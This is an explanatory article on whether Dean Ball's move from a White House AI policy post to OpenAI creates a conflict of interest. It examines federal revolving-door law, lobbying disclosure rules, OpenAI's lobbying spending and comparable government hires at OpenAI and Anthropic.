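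OpenAI gave Ball an obvious opportunity to disagree on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people in the company's essay on human control. Ball shares their aim of keeping people in charge. But he has been sceptical of slowdowns, he worries about labs forming a cartel, and he wrote in August that collective action on AI risk should be as narrow and modest as possible. A shared limit on what every lab may build is very broad collective action, so he would have to explain either why this case is an exception or why his employer is wrong.

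## Is it a conflict of interest for a former government adviser to join a lab?

The day after Ball announced his move, The Next Web observed that when the architect of the government's AI plan joins a leading AI company, it becomes harder to separate writing the rules from benefiting from them. That objection covers three different worries:

- Ball may have favoured AI companies while in office because he hoped one would hire him later.
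- OpenAI may be paying him for access to his former colleagues.
- OpenAI may gain private knowledge of how officials think, which its competitors and the public lack.

Ball left government in August 2025 and started at OpenAI almost eleven months later. That gap makes it hard to argue that he used his office to favor a future employer, and his quarrel with the administration has weakened the argument that he gives OpenAI access to it. The strongest concern in his case is that OpenAI could benefit from his inside knowledge of government, which the law does very little to prevent.

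### Did the hope of a job shape his decisions?

OpenAI had plenty to gain from the AI Action Plan, which called for faster permits for data centres. In January 2025, six months before the plan came out, Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, according to the Revolving Door Project. But Google, Microsoft and every other company building data centres stood to gain from the plan too.

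Ball says he had been thinking about joining a lab for only a few months when OpenAI approached him. An official who wanted a lab job would probably have taken one in August 2025, when his contacts were fresh and he was on good terms with the White House, but Ball went back to a think tank. He had also opposed heavy regulation of AI before he had any official decisions to make. A vaguer hope of joining a lab someday is harder to rule out, since anyone working on AI policy in Washington knows that the labs hire people like him.

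Federal ethics rules deal only with more definite approaches to an employer. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a workplace safety inspector who may not inspect a textile company after sending it his résumé. In another example, an official who has written to a bank offering his services may keep working on a matter that affects banks in general until the bank shows interest. There is no evidence that Ball sent OpenAI such a letter, and even if he had, it would probably not have required him to step aside from the AI Action Plan, which was also general policy.

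The prospect of a private job does not always make officials lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, across 284 cases. On the whole, the results suggested that lawyers hoping to move to private practice pursued cases harder to show their skill, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. An ambitious AI adviser might likewise try to impress future employers by doing the job well.

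### What the law restricts

The main federal law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, mostly stops them from contacting the government on a new employer's behalf in certain circumstances. It does not stop anyone from taking a job, as the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) explains in its summary of the statute.

| What a former official may not do | For how long | Does it apply to Ball? |
|---|---|---|
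| Contact the government about a specific case or contract he worked on | Permanently | Yes |
| Contact the government about a specific case or contract that others handled under his responsibility in his last year | Two years, to August 2027 | Yes |
| Seek official action from his former department or agency | One year, to August 2026 | Only if his pay was high enough |
| Seek official action from his former agency or the government's top appointees | Two years | No, only to the most senior officials |
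| Use confidential information to advise on trade or treaty talks he took part in | One year | Only if he took part in such talks |

The restrictions on specific cases apply at any rank, but they don't cover most of what Ball did. OGE (2006) gives contracts, grants, licences, investigations and lawsuits as examples of such cases, and excludes legislation and general policy-making. If Ball had negotiated an agreement for OpenAI to supply models to the computing programme whose pilot he helped run, he could never contact an agency on OpenAI's behalf about that agreement. But soon after he left, he could have asked the White House on an AI company's behalf to rewrite the AI Action Plan, unless the one-year ban covered him.

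Whether that ban applies depends mainly on pay. It covers officials whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule, a threshold of about $195,000 in 2025. The ordinary civil-service scale stopped at about $163,000 before local supplements, so Ball would have been exempt if he was on it. His salary does not appear to be public.

If Ball earned enough for the lobbying ban to apply, he could not have lobbied anyone in the Executive Office of the President, because the law treats the whole office, including OSTP, as one agency. The ban would have expired about five weeks after he started at OpenAI.

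None of these rules stops Ball from approaching Congress, apart from the narrow one on trade and treaty talks. They also don't stop him from telling OpenAI's lobbyists which official to call and what to say, because the main restrictions cover only a former official's own contacts with the government.

Presidents have often added stricter terms through ethics pledges. Biden's appointees promised not to lobby the executive branch for two years or until the end of his administration, whichever was later. Trump revoked that pledge on his first day back in office and does not appear to have replaced it before Ball left. In his first term, Trump required appointees to promise not to lobby their former agencies for five years, but he released them from that promise at the end of the term. Both pledges restricted lobbying, so Ball could have taken a policy job at OpenAI under either.

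The legal definition of a lobbyist is also narrow. According to *Disclosure of Federal Lobbying Activities* (2018), a Children's Hospital Association guide for hospitals, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if he makes at least two lobbying contacts and spends at least 20% of his working time on lobbying over three months. Ball could therefore lobby a friend in the White House for OpenAI every week without registering, as long as all his lobbying work took up less than 20% of his working time.

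### The Revolving Door Project's case

In its profile of Ball, the Revolving Door Project describes his government work alongside OpenAI's lobbying, but it does not accuse him of breaking any rule. It notes that he and the company both opposed SB 1047 and support federal preemption of state AI laws. It also reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid four outside firms $660,000.

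Other figures support the total. The group's separate profile of Altman lists OpenAI's first-quarter lobbying spending as $1.02 million, in line with the $1 million in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* gives $1.2 million for the second quarter, also from federal disclosures.

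The figure for outside firms is plausible. In the first quarter, Miller Strategies received $150,000, Akin Gump $80,000, and DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs $50,000 each. These payments total $330,000, exactly half of the six-month figure.

A company that employs its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its reported total, according to guidance from State and Federal Communications (2024), which advises companies on lobbying rules, and the law firm Skadden. OpenAI's $2.22 million therefore almost certainly includes the $660,000, so the two figures should not be added together. That would leave about $1.56 million for OpenAI's own staff, trade association dues and other costs. The policy-tracking site Legis1 may have counted such payments twice, since its total for OpenAI up to September 2025, $5.33 million, is higher than the Revolving Door Project's $5.01 million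 up to the end of that year.

OpenAI's lobbying spending is also modest for the industry. Issue One reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter, about five times as much as OpenAI. Anthropic spent roughly $3.5 million over the half-year, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted that it had again outspent OpenAI. Anthropic's lobbying did not stop the government from forcing the company's two best models offline in June.

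All of OpenAI's $2.22 million was for work done before Ball's first day. The spending shows that OpenAI has a large interest in federal policy, but we can't use it to judge what Ball has done for the company.

OpenAI evidently had good access to government before it hired Ball. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists four in-house lobbyists and discloses contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Labor departments. According to Legis1, all four had worked in Congress, one as general counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee and another as deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham. The Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI collaborated with the White House on the June order on testing AI models, which Ball criticised.

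The group is right about the shared positions, but they don't show that OpenAI changed Ball's mind. He held these views before he worked there, and he still differed with the company over which state laws Congress should override. OpenAI may have hired someone it already largely agreed with. That can also distort public debate, because a company can give a friendly writer more time, staff and information than his opponents have.

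OpenAI's defence that Ball's job is research and not lobbying is mostly fair, but the two can overlap. State and Federal Communications says a company must count drafting bill language to share with officials as lobbying. If Ball's team wrote a bill for OpenAI to take to a senator's office, the company would have to report the cost even if Ball never met the senator. An essay for the public would not count in the same way.

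### The roles he holds at the same time

The most troubling details in the Revolving Door Project's profile of Ball are his advisory roles outside government. The profile lists him as an adviser to METR, which assessed AI agents inside OpenAI earlier in the year, and to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports third-party audits of AI systems.

If Ball still advises METR, an OpenAI executive is advising an organisation that judges OpenAI's safety. He may have no say in its assessments, and METR could easily keep him away from any work on his employer. But this would still be a conflict between two current roles, whereas the usual revolving-door complaint is about the government job he left in 2025. He could resolve it by stepping down from METR, or he and METR could publish the terms on which he stays.

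Ball's fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation raises a milder version of the same problem. According to the Revolving Door Project, the foundation's former staff and fellows work at the National Security Council, the State Department and CAISI. These links give Ball ways to reach the administration that don't depend on his four months there. But a shared former employer is weak evidence of influence, since policy specialists in Washington often know one another anyway.

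### What are a former official's connections worth?

Economists have tried to measure whether former officials are paid for their contacts or their expertise, mostly by studying lobbyists. This is difficult because former officials usually bring both, so a high fee could be payment for either.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their policy knowledge in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012). They measured how lobbyists' revenue changed when the member of Congress they had once worked for left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a powerful contact. Those who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their lobbying revenue on average.

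The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the departing politician was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. The lobbyists were therefore unlikely to be losing business gradually for other reasons. But the study measures what clients paid, so it can't show that the contacts changed any law. It also doesn't show that the remaining 76% was payment for expertise, since many of these lobbyists had other contacts.

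Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They found that lobbyists tended to change subjects when the politicians they were connected to moved to different committees. A lobbyist who switches from farming to banking because a senator they know has changed committees is probably selling that connection rather than expertise in either subject.

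These findings apply only loosely to Ball. He worked in the White House for less than four months, earns a salary rather than client fees, and spends much of his time writing for the public, so nobody can use the 24% figure to estimate what his contacts are worth to OpenAI. His former boss, Kratsios, is still in office. But contacts are useful to OpenAI only while they are willing to listen, so Ball's quarrel with the administration could do as much damage as a senator's retirement.

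OpenAI should have expected some of this. Ball had publicly criticised the administration for months before he announced his job, so he was a strange choice if OpenAI mainly wanted someone to win it favour with the White House. But he still had close friends in government, and his contacts could become more valuable under a later administration.

### What Ball knows

Ball's knowledge of government will probably be more useful to OpenAI than his friendships. He ran the negotiations with agencies over the AI Action Plan, so he has a good idea of which departments object to what and how officials settle their differences. That could help OpenAI predict how the government will react to a new model, or adapt a proposal to suit the departments most likely to block it.

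Ball has already shared much of what he knows in public interviews, so Anthropic and Google can learn from it too. Some of it is also out of date, because Sacks and Krishnan, two of the White House advisers he worked with, have since left those posts.

Only OpenAI can ask Ball about particular people and about arguments that never became public. He must keep classified information secret, but he is otherwise largely free to tell colleagues how a senior official thinks.

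The best argument for letting a former government adviser join a lab is that labs need people who understand government. A lab that receives a sudden order like the one Anthropic got in June, or discovers that its own model is dangerous, needs someone who knows which agency can act and what its officials will need to hear. Without that knowledge, the lab could alarm the wrong people or take too long to contact the agency that can help.

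The government needs AI specialists at least as much as the labs do, and it loses one whenever a specialist leaves for a lab. But a long ban on such moves could discourage people who expect to work in industry from serving in government at all. Publishing a record of Ball's meetings with federal officials would be a safeguard with far fewer drawbacks, and it would let outsiders see whether he was acting as a lobbyist in practice.

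Ball's defenders also point to his record of criticizing both labs and government. This is good evidence that he didn't spend his time outside government courting the labs or his former colleagues. It is weaker evidence of how he will act in the future, since that record predates July, when OpenAI began paying him.

### Other hires from government

Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI is a clearer example of the revolving door. The company appointed him senior counsellor for national security modernisation on 2 November, about two months after he resigned as army secretary. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a change that could benefit companies such as OpenAI. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg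 that the company was hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies.

Driscoll reportedly clashed with Hegseth, the defence secretary, so he too may be less welcome among his former colleagues than his title suggests. There is no evidence that he favoured OpenAI while in office. But he ran a military service until very recently, so the worries about his past decisions and his access are more serious than they are for Ball.

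The law is also stricter with Driscoll because of his senior post. For a year after leaving, he may not seek official action from anyone in the Defense Department on OpenAI's behalf, or help a foreign government influence a decision by an American agency. He will need to be careful about the second restriction, because OpenAI says his job focuses particularly on working with American allies.

OpenAI has made similar appointments to its boards. In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had recently led the National Security Agency, joined its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* objected that OpenAI should not use safety concerns to push through such an appointment. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the same committee. He had worked at CAISI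 under two administrations, so he probably knows far more than Ball about how the government tests frontier models.

Anthropic hired officials from the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, became its head of national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, until February 2025 and joined Anthropic within a few months. While she was in charge, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agreements involved specific companies, so the permanent ban almost certainly stops her from representing Anthropic to the government about its agreement. At Anthropic she took on a programme to spread the benefits of AI, which is not a lobbying job.

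Anthropic can't have hired Chhabra or Kelly mainly for their influence in the Trump White House, where having worked for Biden was more likely to hurt than help. It probably wanted their expertise, though it may also have been thinking about the next Democratic administration.

OpenAI's lobbying team is a clearer example of the company buying political connections. In September 2026 it added three people to work on state policy (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, was a chief of staff at Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives. Thomas MacLellan, who works on state cyber defence, came from the cybersecurity industry and had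 earlier worked for the National Governors Association.

All three had relevant experience, and both Schumer and Harvill-Childs had handled public policy for other technology companies. They will help persuade large states to pass similar AI laws until those laws amount to a national standard, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". That work depends on winning over legislators in both parties, and OpenAI gave it to Global Affairs rather than to Ball's team.
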